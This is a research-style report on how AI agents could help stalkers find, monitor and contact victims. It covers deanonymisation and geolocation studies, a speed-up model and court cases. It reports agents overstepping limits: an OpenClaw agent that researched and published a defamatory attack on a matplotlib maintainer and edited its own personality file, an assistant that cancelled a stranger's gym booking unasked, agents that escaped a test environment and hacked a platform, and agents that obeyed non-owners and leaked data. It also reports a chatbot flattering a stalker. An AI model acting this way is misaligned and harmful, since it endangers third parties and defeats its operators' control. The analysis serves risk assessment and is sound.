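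The best evidence on newer models comes from Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026). They generated 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. They tested 15 configurations of models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The five best each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Their average times per interview ranged from 41 seconds to a little over four minutes. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a provider monitoring their use.

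The agents often suggested several names for one interview, and most of the names were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names were correct. But the agents also rated their own confidence, and when Wen and Li counted only the names with a high rating, 89 to 97 per cent were correct. A pursuer could use those ratings to discard bad guesses fairly reliably.

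Newer models did much better. GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, named the right person in 42 per cent of the 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, did so in 95 per cent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates progress, because GPT-4.1 mini was a small model that did no extended reasoning.

### Working out where a photograph comes from

*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports an early test of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on 50 private selfies from the internet. The model estimated where the photos were taken far more accurately than non-experts could.

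Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, ran a larger test with 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six world regions. They left out famous landmarks and any embedded location data. Most photos came from public collections, and eight members of the research group contributed 46 of their own. Gemini 3 Flash placed 26 per cent of the photos within 1 km of the correct location and 58 per cent within 25 km, for about 17 cents each. GPT-5 mini placed 17 and 48 per cent within those distances, for about 12 cents each.

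Half of Gemini's guesses were within about 9 km of the true location, but its average error was 521 km because about one guess in 20 was more than 2,500 km off. A guess that is far off may contain no sign that it is wrong.

A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. A stalker will therefore seldom get an address from one photo. He could still learn which town a victim has moved to, and he may recognise her car once he gets there.

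The results also depend on how someone uses the model. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5 mini for the location, its answer was within 1 km for 8 per cent of the photos, or 11 per cent with web search. It reached 17 per cent only with a more structured approach, so a casual user would probably do worse.

Precise guesses usually relied on small details such as signs, while plants and climate mostly helped to identify the region. The researchers found that changing a few of those details before posting a photo cut the share of photos Gemini could place within 1 km from 26 to 4 per cent, at about six cents a photo. That helps with photos the victim posts herself, but it wouldn't have helped Dana with the pictures her running club put online.

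### Why agents do this well

A patient person could do most of what these agents did. An agent can read dozens of pages quickly and notice that a job title on one page and a hobby on another fit the same person. It can then check each candidate against the remaining clues, which people tend to find tedious. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, and that the main change is the lower cost.

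Wen and Li's results suggest that agents fail mostly because they never find a page about the person, and less often because they misjudge a page they have found. Even the best configuration brought up the right person in its search results for only 53 per cent of the interviews. When the right person did appear anywhere in the results, the agents identified them in 91 per cent of cases.

If so, taking information offline should protect people better than trying to confuse the agent, but it would not protect everyone. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28 per cent of the people in Wen and Li's study without web access, because facts about these people were already in the models' training data. The academics in Chen and colleagues' study were evidently not well known enough to be identified this way.

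### When the agent names the wrong person

If an agent gives a stalker the wrong address, he may go to a stranger's home. Agents can make this mistake when the victim has a common name. In Futurism's test, Grok often returned a list of people with similar names and their purported home addresses. Agents can also rely on old records, which endangers whoever lives at the address now. The seven outdated addresses in that test might convince a stalker who remembered that the victim used to live in the area.

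Agents can also settle on a candidate too early. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of mistakes by search agents, describes a case where Kimi K2.6 had to identify someone from three biographical clues. The model relied on a short search-result summary without checking it and named a real but unrelated person. Wen and Li found a similar problem on a larger scale. When the right person was in the search results but the agent failed to choose them, it named someone else in 82 per cent of cases.

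Errors become more common when there may be nobody to find. A stalker often doesn't know whether the victim has an anonymous account at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let p be the share of the people searched for who really have an account in the pool. Among those people, let T be the share whom the system matches correctly and F the share whom it matches to the wrong account. Among the people with no account, let W be the share for whom the system picks one anyway. The proportion of its answers that are correct is then

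p × T / (p × T + p × F + (1 − p) × W).

In an invented example, T is 55 per cent and F and W are 5 per cent each. If everyone has an account, 92 per cent of the accounts the system picks belong to the right person. If only one person in ten has an account, the figure drops to 52 per cent.

A more cautious system can avoid most of these errors by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9 per cent of the matches while keeping 90 per cent of its answers correct. But a stalker has no reason to be cautious. Someone convinced that an account belongs to his former girlfriend may act on a weak match and threaten a stranger, who would not know why.

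### Could an agent find someone who has moved and hidden?

Nearly everyone in these tests was easier to find than a victim in hiding. Chen and colleagues chose academics partly because so much information about them is public, which makes them close to a worst case for privacy. Lermen and colleagues' subjects had linked their own accounts to their real names, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably inflates the success rate. Wen and Li's subjects had volunteered to answer strangers' questions in public.

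Even among those subjects, the agents' success varied widely. Averaged across configurations, they confidently and correctly identified 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together usually point to one person, whereas even a well-known actor shares each film credit with a whole cast. When the agents were confident about an actor, they were wrong about half the time.

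People who post more are also easier to identify. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the system had to match two sets of film comments written by the same Reddit user. It succeeded for 3 per cent of users when the two sets had one film in common and for 48 per cent when they had ten or more.

Success rates also fall sharply when researchers don't select promising cases. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and judged that it had correctly identified nine (27 per cent). Wen and Li tested all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that held up in repeated runs. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 identifiable interviews (4.2 per cent) in the same set. All three counts are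 estimates because nobody has an official list of the right answers.

The rate at which an agent can name an ordinary person from an ordinary text is probably closer to a few per cent than to 67 per cent. It may be higher when the stalker is a former partner, who already knows far more about the victim than any agent did in these tests.

The results for academics seem a reasonable guide for someone like Dana, who has changed jobs but still has a public life. A staff page at her new employer would be enough to find her office. A woman who has moved to a refuge, changed her number and closed her accounts may have no such page, and an agent that searches for her is likely to return her old address or a namesake. Her safety then depends partly on what other people publish about her. In Chen and colleagues' second study, three quarters of the volunteers found information about themselves that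 someone had published without their consent.

All of these studies measured individual searches. A victim in hiding who can't be found now might become easy to find after her daughter's school puts a class photo online, and an agent that repeats the search every day could find the photo soon after it appears. None of the studies tested repeated searches over time or searches for people who were trying not to be found.

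## Which parts of a stalking campaign could an agent take over, and which still need a person?

Besides finding the victim, a stalker may write to her, post about her, read her messages or wait outside her home. An agent would be much more useful for some of these than for others. The table sorts the twelve behaviours in the US stalking survey by what each one requires of the stalker.

| Group | Behaviours in the survey | Could an agent do it? | Evidence |
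|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Monitoring through social media; pressing friends or family for information | Yes, for public posts. It could also write to friends and family, who might not answer. | Good for single searches; none for monitoring over weeks |
| Sending or publishing | Calls, voice messages and texts; emails and online messages; posting or threatening to post material; leaving or sending unwanted items | Yes, for text, if it has an account to send from. It could order a gift but not leave one on a doorstep. | Fair for a week of text conversation; weak for calls and gifts |
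| Getting into devices or accounts | Spying with devices or software; tracking with a device or app | It could help, mainly by going through what a device collects. | Survivors' accounts of how abusers get access; no test on a victim's phone |
| Being physically present | Following or watching; showing up; waiting; sneaking into a home or car | No, though it could suggest where and when to go. | These acts need a body |

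The survey behind the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Stalking Victimization, 2016* (2021) divides stalking into physical and technological, but this division is a poor guide to what software could take over. The survey counts unwanted cards, letters, presents and flowers as physical, but an agent that can fill in an order form could send flowers to Dana's office. It counts spyware as technological, but the stalker often needs the victim's phone in his hand to install it.

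### Evidence for each group

The evidence is strongest for information gathering, because researchers have timed agents doing it. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes a system that profiles people from their public social media accounts. In a test on 14 volunteers, it took about eight and a half minutes and cost less than 20 cents per person, and it scored 97 per cent on a measure that penalises both wrong facts and missed ones. It also predicted, better than chance, which of several personalised approaches each volunteer would find most appealing. The sample is small, but the last result suggests that a profile could help a pursuer decide what to write as well as where to send it.

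Pressuring a target's friends and family is harder to automate. An agent could write to the target's sister, but whether she replies depends on who she thinks is asking.

An agent with a suitable account can send as many messages and publish as many posts as the account allows. How much work this saves depends on the campaign. A person can write one cruel post in a few minutes, so automating it saves very little time, but keeping up several false identities that all answer replies takes whole evenings.

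For devices and accounts, the main obstacle is usually access. In the New York study by Freed and colleagues, 20 participants described abusers who had bought the victim's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. At least ten cases involved devices the abuser had given the couple's children. An agent adds little to that kind of access, although it could save the abuser from reading everything himself.

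A stranger has no such access and would have to break in. Agents are getting better at this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These were a leading lab's research agents, so the incident is weak evidence about what a stalker could do to a victim's phone, but strangers may gain access as agents improve.

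Anything that requires physical presence, such as following the victim, still needs a person. The stalker could pay somebody else to do it, and an agent might even make the arrangements.

### How much faster could a whole campaign run?

The steps that stay human limit how much an agent can speed up the whole. Suppose an agent can take over a share p of the total effort and does that share s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole campaign runs

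1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run in parallel.

Suppose two stalkers each spend 20 hours a week on a victim, and an agent works 20 times faster than either of them. The first spends six hours following his victim and waiting outside her home, and 14 hours searching and writing, so p, the share of the work an agent could take over, is 0.7. The agent would cut those 14 hours to 42 minutes, but he would still spend six hours on the street, so his total would fall to 6.7 hours, about three times faster. The second works almost entirely online and has to do only one hour himself, so p is 0.95. His total would fall to just under two hours, about ten times faster.

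| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 20 times faster | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Agent 200 times faster | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| Upper limit, however fast the agent | 3.3 | 20 |

Agents help online harassment more than in-person stalking because nearly all of it consists of reading, writing and sending messages. Better models would widen that difference. An agent ten times faster than the one in the example would nearly double the gain for the man harassing someone online, but would barely help the one stalking in person.

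These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how stalkers divide their time, so p is a guess. The study by Chen and colleagues gives some basis for s, but the value depends on whether one measures time per fact or time per person. Human searchers took about 71 seconds to find each fact and the GPT-4o agent about 4.5 seconds, so the agent was 16 times faster. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent was only about five times faster per fact. Both agents collected far more about each person than the humans did, so the speedup per person was smaller. The GPT-4o agent was three and a half times faster than the humans, and the Gemini agent was slightly slower.

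The stalker's own effort may also be a better measure than elapsed time. He can go to work while an agent searches, so he spends only the minute it takes to type the request. By that measure, the gain is close to the upper limit in the table even if the agent is slow.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights each step by the hours it takes, but the shortest step can matter most. Amy Boyer's killer was obsessed with her for years and spent very little of that time ordering her workplace address. Automating the order would hardly have changed his total hours, but the address was what he lacked. An agent that supplies a missing address may enable a stalker who has only fantasized about a victim to confront them in person.

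The formula also assumes that the campaign stays the same size, but a stalker who saves 13 hours a week on searching and writing may spend that time outside his victim's flat.

In 2016 the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked victims whose stalking had ended why it had stopped, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason the stalking stopped | Share of victims whose stalking had stopped |
|---|---|
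| Victim changed or blocked a number or account, or got a new device | 23% |
| Victim talked to the stalker | 12% |
| Victim moved | 8% |
| Friend or relative intervened | 7% |
| Police intervened | 7% |
| Stalker was arrested or jailed | 5% |
| Stalker started a new relationship | 3% |
| Victim did not know | 21% |

These are victims' impressions, and the survey had no category for stalkers who lost interest. Still, several of the things victims credited with ending the stalking would work less well against an agent. A new phone number protects Dana only until an agent finds it. Asking Rob to stop helps only if he reads the message, and he may never see it if his agent handles the replies. Rob might also meet someone else and forget that the agent is running.

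An agent doesn't get tired or lose interest, though it needs an account, a working computer and usually somebody paying the bill. It also doesn't reliably stop when it meets an obstacle. Axios describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a full gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list without being asked to. If a stalker tells an agent to "get a message to her" after she has blocked him, the agent might also find a way around the block, but no published test has run an agent against someone who keeps blocking it.

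Shame restrains some people, and an agent has none. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises the closest experiments, 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for higher reports. When they reported it themselves, 95 per cent were honest. That fell to about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report, and to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to choose a goal for it, on a scale from accuracy to profit. People seem to find it easier to do wrong when they don't have to give explicit instructions for it.

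Stalking leaves plenty of room for that kind of vagueness, since "keep me posted on how she's doing" is easier to type than an instruction to spy on her. However, the die-roll cheats took only a little money from researchers and didn't frighten anyone. Many pursuers also feel no shame. People who monitor a partner often think suspected infidelity justifies it, and doxers often think their victims deserve it. The extra distance would therefore matter most for people who are tempted to harass someone but currently hold back.

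When asked outright to cheat in the die-roll task, human helpers complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent. A friend asked to help a stalker may refuse or warn the victim. Models may well treat a request to harass somebody differently from a request to cheat at dice, so the 93 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply to stalking.

Finally, the formula compares an agent with a stalker who could do the same work by hand, but some stalkers could not. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues argue in *Invisible No More* (2026) that chatbots make abuse more dangerous than older technology did because their advice is detailed and fits the user's situation. That is plausible, but very little research supports it. They reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of the 12 were about one companion app, Replika, and nine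 used data from 2023 or earlier.

### Can an agent keep up contact for days?

The best evidence on sustained automated contact comes from fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds an affectionate relationship by text over weeks or months and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, most of them trafficked and forced to take part. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent did the scripted work of making contact and winning trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

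That 87 per cent is one of the few real figures available for something like p. If an agent did all of that work 20 times faster, the formula would give a nearly sixfold gain. This result is rough because the 87 per cent is a share of staff rather than of effort.

The scammers had automated only part of the work. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies that a person then sent. None described an agent running the whole trust-building stage. They said the main barrier was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models.

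Gressel and colleagues ran a trial to test whether an agent could do that stage alone. Thirty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, enrolled in what they thought was a study of how people form relationships online, and 22 finished it. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The volunteers believed both partners were human. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

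The agent succeeded with 46 per cent of the volunteers, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007), and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages. When it made mistakes, such as forgetting someone's name, they accepted its excuses. A few suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all persuaded themselves otherwise. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it.

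The trial had 22 participants, so the gap in installations was about six people. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, who had less reason to try hard than a scammer with a quota. The trial shows fairly convincingly that an agent can keep up a friendly conversation for a week without being caught, but it is much weaker evidence that agents are better at this than people.

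Because harassment differs from fraud, the trial overstates what an agent could achieve in some respects and understates it in others. It overstates it in two respects. The volunteers had agreed to reply every day, while a stalking victim wants the contact to end and will probably block it. Scammers also drop people who don't answer, but a stalker wants one particular person, who is often the least likely to answer.

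But a harasser doesn't need to win anyone's trust. Fifty crude messages from unknown accounts can terrify someone even if they don't fool her, and sending them is much easier than what the agent managed in the trial. The trial is most relevant to stalkers who approach victims under a false identity, as Matthew Hardy did with his invented profiles. A victim who has cut off her former partner might still chat with him for a week if he poses as a pleasant stranger.

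Scammers and stalkers also have different motives. A scam boss regards conversation as a labour cost and will automate it as soon as that is cheap enough. Many stalkers presumably want the contact itself, so Rob may not want software to write to Dana for him.

### Who would gain most?

Most victims know their stalker, which is a good reason to doubt that agents will change stalking much. A man who pays for his ex-wife's phone and collects the children from her every other Friday doesn't need to search for her. If so, agents would mainly help strangers, people pursuing public figures, and stalkers whose victims have fled.

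The survey partly supports this and in one respect goes further. According to the Office on Violence Against Women, strangers made up 30 per cent of stalkers in purely physical cases, 19 per cent in purely technological cases and 12 per cent in cases that involved both. So about a third of all stranger cases involved no technology. Many of those stalkers probably noticed the victim in a street or a shop and knew where to find her again, so an agent would be little help to them either.

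That leaves roughly 410,000 Americans a year whose stalker was a stranger and used technology, or 12 per cent of all victims. The true figure is probably higher, because many victims stalked only through technology couldn't say who was doing it. The formula gives the largest gains for stalking by strangers who use technology.

It is harder to say how this applies to public figures, because the survey doesn't identify them. A judge or a legislator has many potential pursuers who know only her name and face. An agent that made it easy to find her home address from her name would help all of them, even if very few ever used it.

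Although most stalkers know their victims, an agent could still help them, most clearly when the victim has fled. A former husband may know a great deal about his ex-wife but not where she lives after she moves. Scaled up, the 2016 survey answers suggest that about 190,000 victims thought the stalking had stopped at least partly because they moved, and about 540,000 because they had blocked the stalker or changed their number, account or device. Many of them presumably knew their stalker. Distance alone may have been enough to protect some of those who moved, but others are safe only while their address stays hard to find. A former husband can give an agent far more to search with than a stranger could, such as his ex-wife's profession, her sister's name and the breed of her dog.

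Stalkers who know their victims might also use agents to contact them, not only to search. A former partner remembers old arguments and private jokes, and messages that draw on them could be more frightening than a stranger's. But most stalkers make contact too rarely to need help with it. Among those who know their victims, agents would mainly help the small group who already contact them dozens or hundreds of times, and those who have recently lost track of them.

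## What has happened in real cases so far?

In most cases that have reached the courts or the press, a stalker or harasser used an AI model for advice, text or images and did everything else himself. The clearest case of an agent attacking a named person involved no stalker and began in February 2026 with a disagreement over a small piece of code.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library for the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. He and the other maintainers decide which changes proposed by outsiders go into the software. They had received so many poor AI-written proposals that they began to require a human contributor who could show an understanding of the code.

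An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make the library slightly faster. Willison (2026) noted that it was responding to a task the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue", a label for tasks meant for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it. He closed the proposal.

The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name, and linked to it under the closed proposal. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information. The post attributed his decision to prejudice and a fear of being replaced, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable". It later published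 an apology but left the attack online.

Shambaugh found from records on the programming site GitHub that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack came eight hours into that period.

The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders for almost everything, and blog often about its work. They said they ran it on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

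The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was posted. The operator also wrote that they "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding denials suggest that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they then left it running for six days.

### Did anyone tell it to do this?

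Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

One of his arguments for autonomy is that the agent did broad research and published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have by hand. Its prose also differs from the operator's, which has spelling mistakes and wanders more. He also argues that a troll would probably have attacked other people too, while this agent apologised and went back to submitting code.

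The agent's personality file may help explain its behavior. OpenClaw loads this plain-English file at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right, but also one not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator said they did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The operator may have written an aggressive character, or the character may have become aggressive through the agent's own edits.

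Others doubt that the agent acted alone. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post about the case, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suspected that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, had taken the rejection personally and had used the character to retaliate. The operator is anonymous, waited days to come forward and had reason to play down their part.

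There is good evidence that software wrote and posted the attack, but much weaker evidence about who wanted it. A person can type "hit back at him" in a few seconds, and the public trace would be almost the same if no one had given an instruction. The operator's private messages and the agent's logs could show whether someone did, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the agent was deleted, so the logs are probably gone.

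Whether the operator ordered the attack may matter less to a victim than to a researcher, because either way a brief instruction was enough to produce a researched attack on a stranger. That instruction was either a short message ordering the attack or "you respond, dont ask me".

### What it did to him

Shambaugh estimated, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post instead of to his account or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

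Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would be. He already knew how OpenClaw worked, had removed his details from data brokers and could spend hours that day writing a reply. He also recognised that the author was an agent, so he did not think the post came from an obsessive person who might turn up at his house. Someone who had never heard of OpenClaw might well have been frightened. Even so, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026), the Casualty Actuarial Society's interview with him, says that he went public at "tremendous cost to his privacy".

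The attack lasted a few hours. The agent published no home address, made no threats and, as far as Shambaugh reports, did not target him again. It kept working for 59 hours, but on coding. The incident therefore shows that an agent can research and defame a particular person in the real world, but it gives very little evidence about whether one would pursue somebody for weeks.

An agent can also send people unwanted messages when no one intends harm. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who had been using OpenClaw for a daily news digest. Boyd says that after he gave it access to his messaging app, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

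### Two weeks with agents in a laboratory

In the same month, twenty AI researchers were trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave in a two-week test. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, a chat server, memory and nearly unrestricted use of a computer. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents first received only the names of people in the laboratory and had to find their email addresses and send them a greeting. They sometimes failed to find the right address, and a person had to correct them. This is a far easier version of a stalker's first task, and the agents did not do it reliably.

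One agent made repeated contact by mistake. It had been told to check its email and respond when appropriate, but it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers had to revise its instructions over several days to fix this. A stalking victim would experience the same fault as relentless contact, even if the operator had not intended it.

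The study also reports that agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, and shared libellous material with each other. A stalker without an agent might therefore be able to get information about a victim from the victim's own agent or a friend's.

To the researchers' surprise, their agents rarely used the scheduling tools unless an owner directed them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. This may be the most useful finding for judging the Shambaugh case, where MJ Rathbun seems much more independent. But its operator had told it to schedule its own work and to stop asking, which could explain much of the difference. The finding is also a reason to doubt that ordinary agents often turn on people unprompted.

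None of this gives a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of things going wrong. They also let untrusted people talk to an agent directly, which OpenClaw advises against.

### James Florence

James Florence is the Massachusetts man mentioned earlier, whose chatbot posed as a professor he had stalked. His use of chatbots was still an allegation in January 2025, when the U.S. Attorney's Office announced his plea agreement in *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*. He pleaded guilty that April to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and in July a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

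*Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), a U.S. Attorney's Office announcement based on court filings, reports that Florence used one victim's name, image and personal details to program at least three chatbots on several platforms. The chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. He also used AI tools and ordinary photo editing to make fake nude pictures of his victims.

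Florence did nearly everything else himself. He broke into women's accounts, stole their underwear, published their home addresses and urged strangers to torment them. He knew his victims personally, and some had thought of him as a close friend. He ran 62 accounts across nearly 30 platforms. He also set up notifications for when a victim changed her online biography, which was a simple form of automated monitoring.

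His campaign began as early as 2008, according to the sentencing announcement, though the charging documents start in 2014. Both dates are years before chatbots that could convincingly pose as a person were widely available, so chatbots cannot explain why he stalked these women or why he continued.

But the chatbots could keep sending strangers to a victim without him. When he went to prison, many of his victims were still receiving threatening messages from people he had never met, which shows that a campaign like this depends little on its author once others join in. The announcement does not specify how many of those people came from the chatbots and how many from his posts.

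Because the defendant pleaded guilty and was sentenced, this is the best-established case in which an AI system itself passed on information that endangered a victim. But a plea does not prove every detail in the filings, and a cyberstalking charge does not require prosecutors to prove that the defendant used AI.

### Brett Dadig

That caution matters more in the case of Brett Dadig, the Pennsylvania podcaster. He pleaded guilty to 11 of the 14 counts against him. WPXI reported a sentence of nearly four years, within the federal guideline range of 41 to 51 months reported by TribLive.

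What ChatGPT told Dadig is much less certain, because prosecutors took much of their account from what he said on his podcast. The indictment, as quoted by 404 Media, describes him calling ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to continue the podcast because "haters" meant money, suggested that he might meet his future wife at a gym, and told him to keep messaging women. Ward, in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, describes the encouragement as something Dadig claimed.

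Dadig had reason to exaggerate, because he made a living, or hoped to, by presenting himself as a man with a destiny, and saying that ChatGPT agreed with him supported that image. But chatbots often flatter their users, and he made the remarks before his arrest, when he had no criminal charge to excuse. His story is plausible, but how the conversations went and how much he had told ChatGPT about the women could be confirmed only from the chat logs.

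The quoted passages, if accurate, show ChatGPT giving general encouragement and advice on where to meet women, but not locating a victim or writing a threat. Dadig did the stalking himself. According to the indictment, he tried to get some of the women fired and, in Iowa, put his hands around one woman's neck.

It is also hard to say how much the chatbot's encouragement changed his behavior. 404 Media reported that gyms first banned him in the summer of 2024, before the period covered by the charges. His lawyer said, according to TribLive, that he had bipolar disorder and was severely ill at the time of the crimes. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with an ill man who is already harassing women may make him worse, but he may also get worse without it.

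### At least ten fixations

In February 2026 Futurism reported that it had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person, ending in domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. Dupré repeated the count in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, which describes the lawsuit mentioned earlier. No court has tested the lawsuit's claims.

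Ten cases show that Dadig's was not an isolated case, but they are too few to establish how common such cases are. If only one in a thousand of the 3.4 million Americans stalked in a year had a stalker who discussed them with a chatbot, there would be 3,400 cases. Because so many people use chatbots, many stalkers would talk to them even if the conversations had no effect on what the stalkers did.

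A useful study would compare people who talked to a chatbot about their fixation on someone with similar people who didn't. Journalists can't make that comparison because they hear only about the cases that ended badly. They wouldn't hear about a jealous man who decided not to drive to his ex-wife's house because a chatbot talked him out of it.

### When a government is the harasser

AI companies can see some abuse that never reaches a court. In a February 2025 report, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write English-language comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident living abroad.

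A year later, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger campaign against government critics. According to those reports, people posed as US immigration officials to frighten one dissident, and forged court documents to try to get another's social media account removed. The campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, though the reports also mentioned other AI models.

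These accounts come from OpenAI, which chooses what to publish from logs that outsiders can't inspect. They suggest that states use AI to save effort within campaigns that people run. A government that can assign hundreds of staff needs an agent that works nonstop less than a lone stalker does, although it could also afford many more agents.

### How strong is the record?

Some recent prosecutions concern AI-made sexual images and involve neither an agent nor a chatbot's advice. Joshua Stilman pleaded guilty to cyberstalking a social media influencer after making such images from her public photographs (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography*). James Strahler received a 15-year sentence for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act'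 Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The table sorts the cases involving private individuals by what the AI did, and Florence appears in it twice.

| What the AI did | Cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent researched and attacked a named person | Shambaugh | Strong that an agent did it; disputed whether someone told it to |
| An agent sent people unwanted messages by accident | Boyd | The owner's own account |
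| A chatbot posed as the victim and told strangers how to find her | Florence | Strong: court filings, guilty plea and sentence |
| Image tools produced fake sexual pictures | Florence, Stilman, Strahler | Strong: guilty pleas or a sentence |
| A chatbot advised or encouraged a pursuer | Dadig, the OpenAI lawsuit, at least ten counted by Futurism (possibly overlapping) | Strong that Dadig stalked; weaker on what the chatbots told the pursuers |

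In two cases an AI agent acted, and in roughly a dozen an AI gave advice or encouragement. Neither of the agent cases involved a stalker, and none of the others involved an agent that searched for a victim or contacted her for weeks.

Part of the reason may be that such cases take time to surface. OpenClaw spread widely only at the end of January 2026. Dadig's crimes began in May 2025, and he was charged that November and sentenced the following October. On that timetable, someone who started stalking with an agent in February 2026 would have been charged by August and would be sentenced in the summer of 2027. Other cases may take longer, because Dadig broadcast his threats under his own name. Florence, who hid his identity, was not arrested until 2024, at least ten years after he began.

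It would also be harder to recognise that an agent was involved. Dadig told his listeners about ChatGPT, and police who seize a phone may find a chat history, but a victim who gets 50 messages from unknown accounts sees only the messages. Under one of Shambaugh's posts, a commenter wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had closed accounts because of it. Nobody appears to have investigated her story. The bots may have been simple scripts without an AI model, and she would have had no way to tell.

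Only a minority of victims go to the police, and those who do may not mention AI or be asked about it. Journalists then choose among the cases that remain. Shambaugh had a blog and the technical knowledge to explain what had happened to him. A woman hiding from a former husband has good reason not to publish anything, so her case is much less likely to become known, even if an agent found her.

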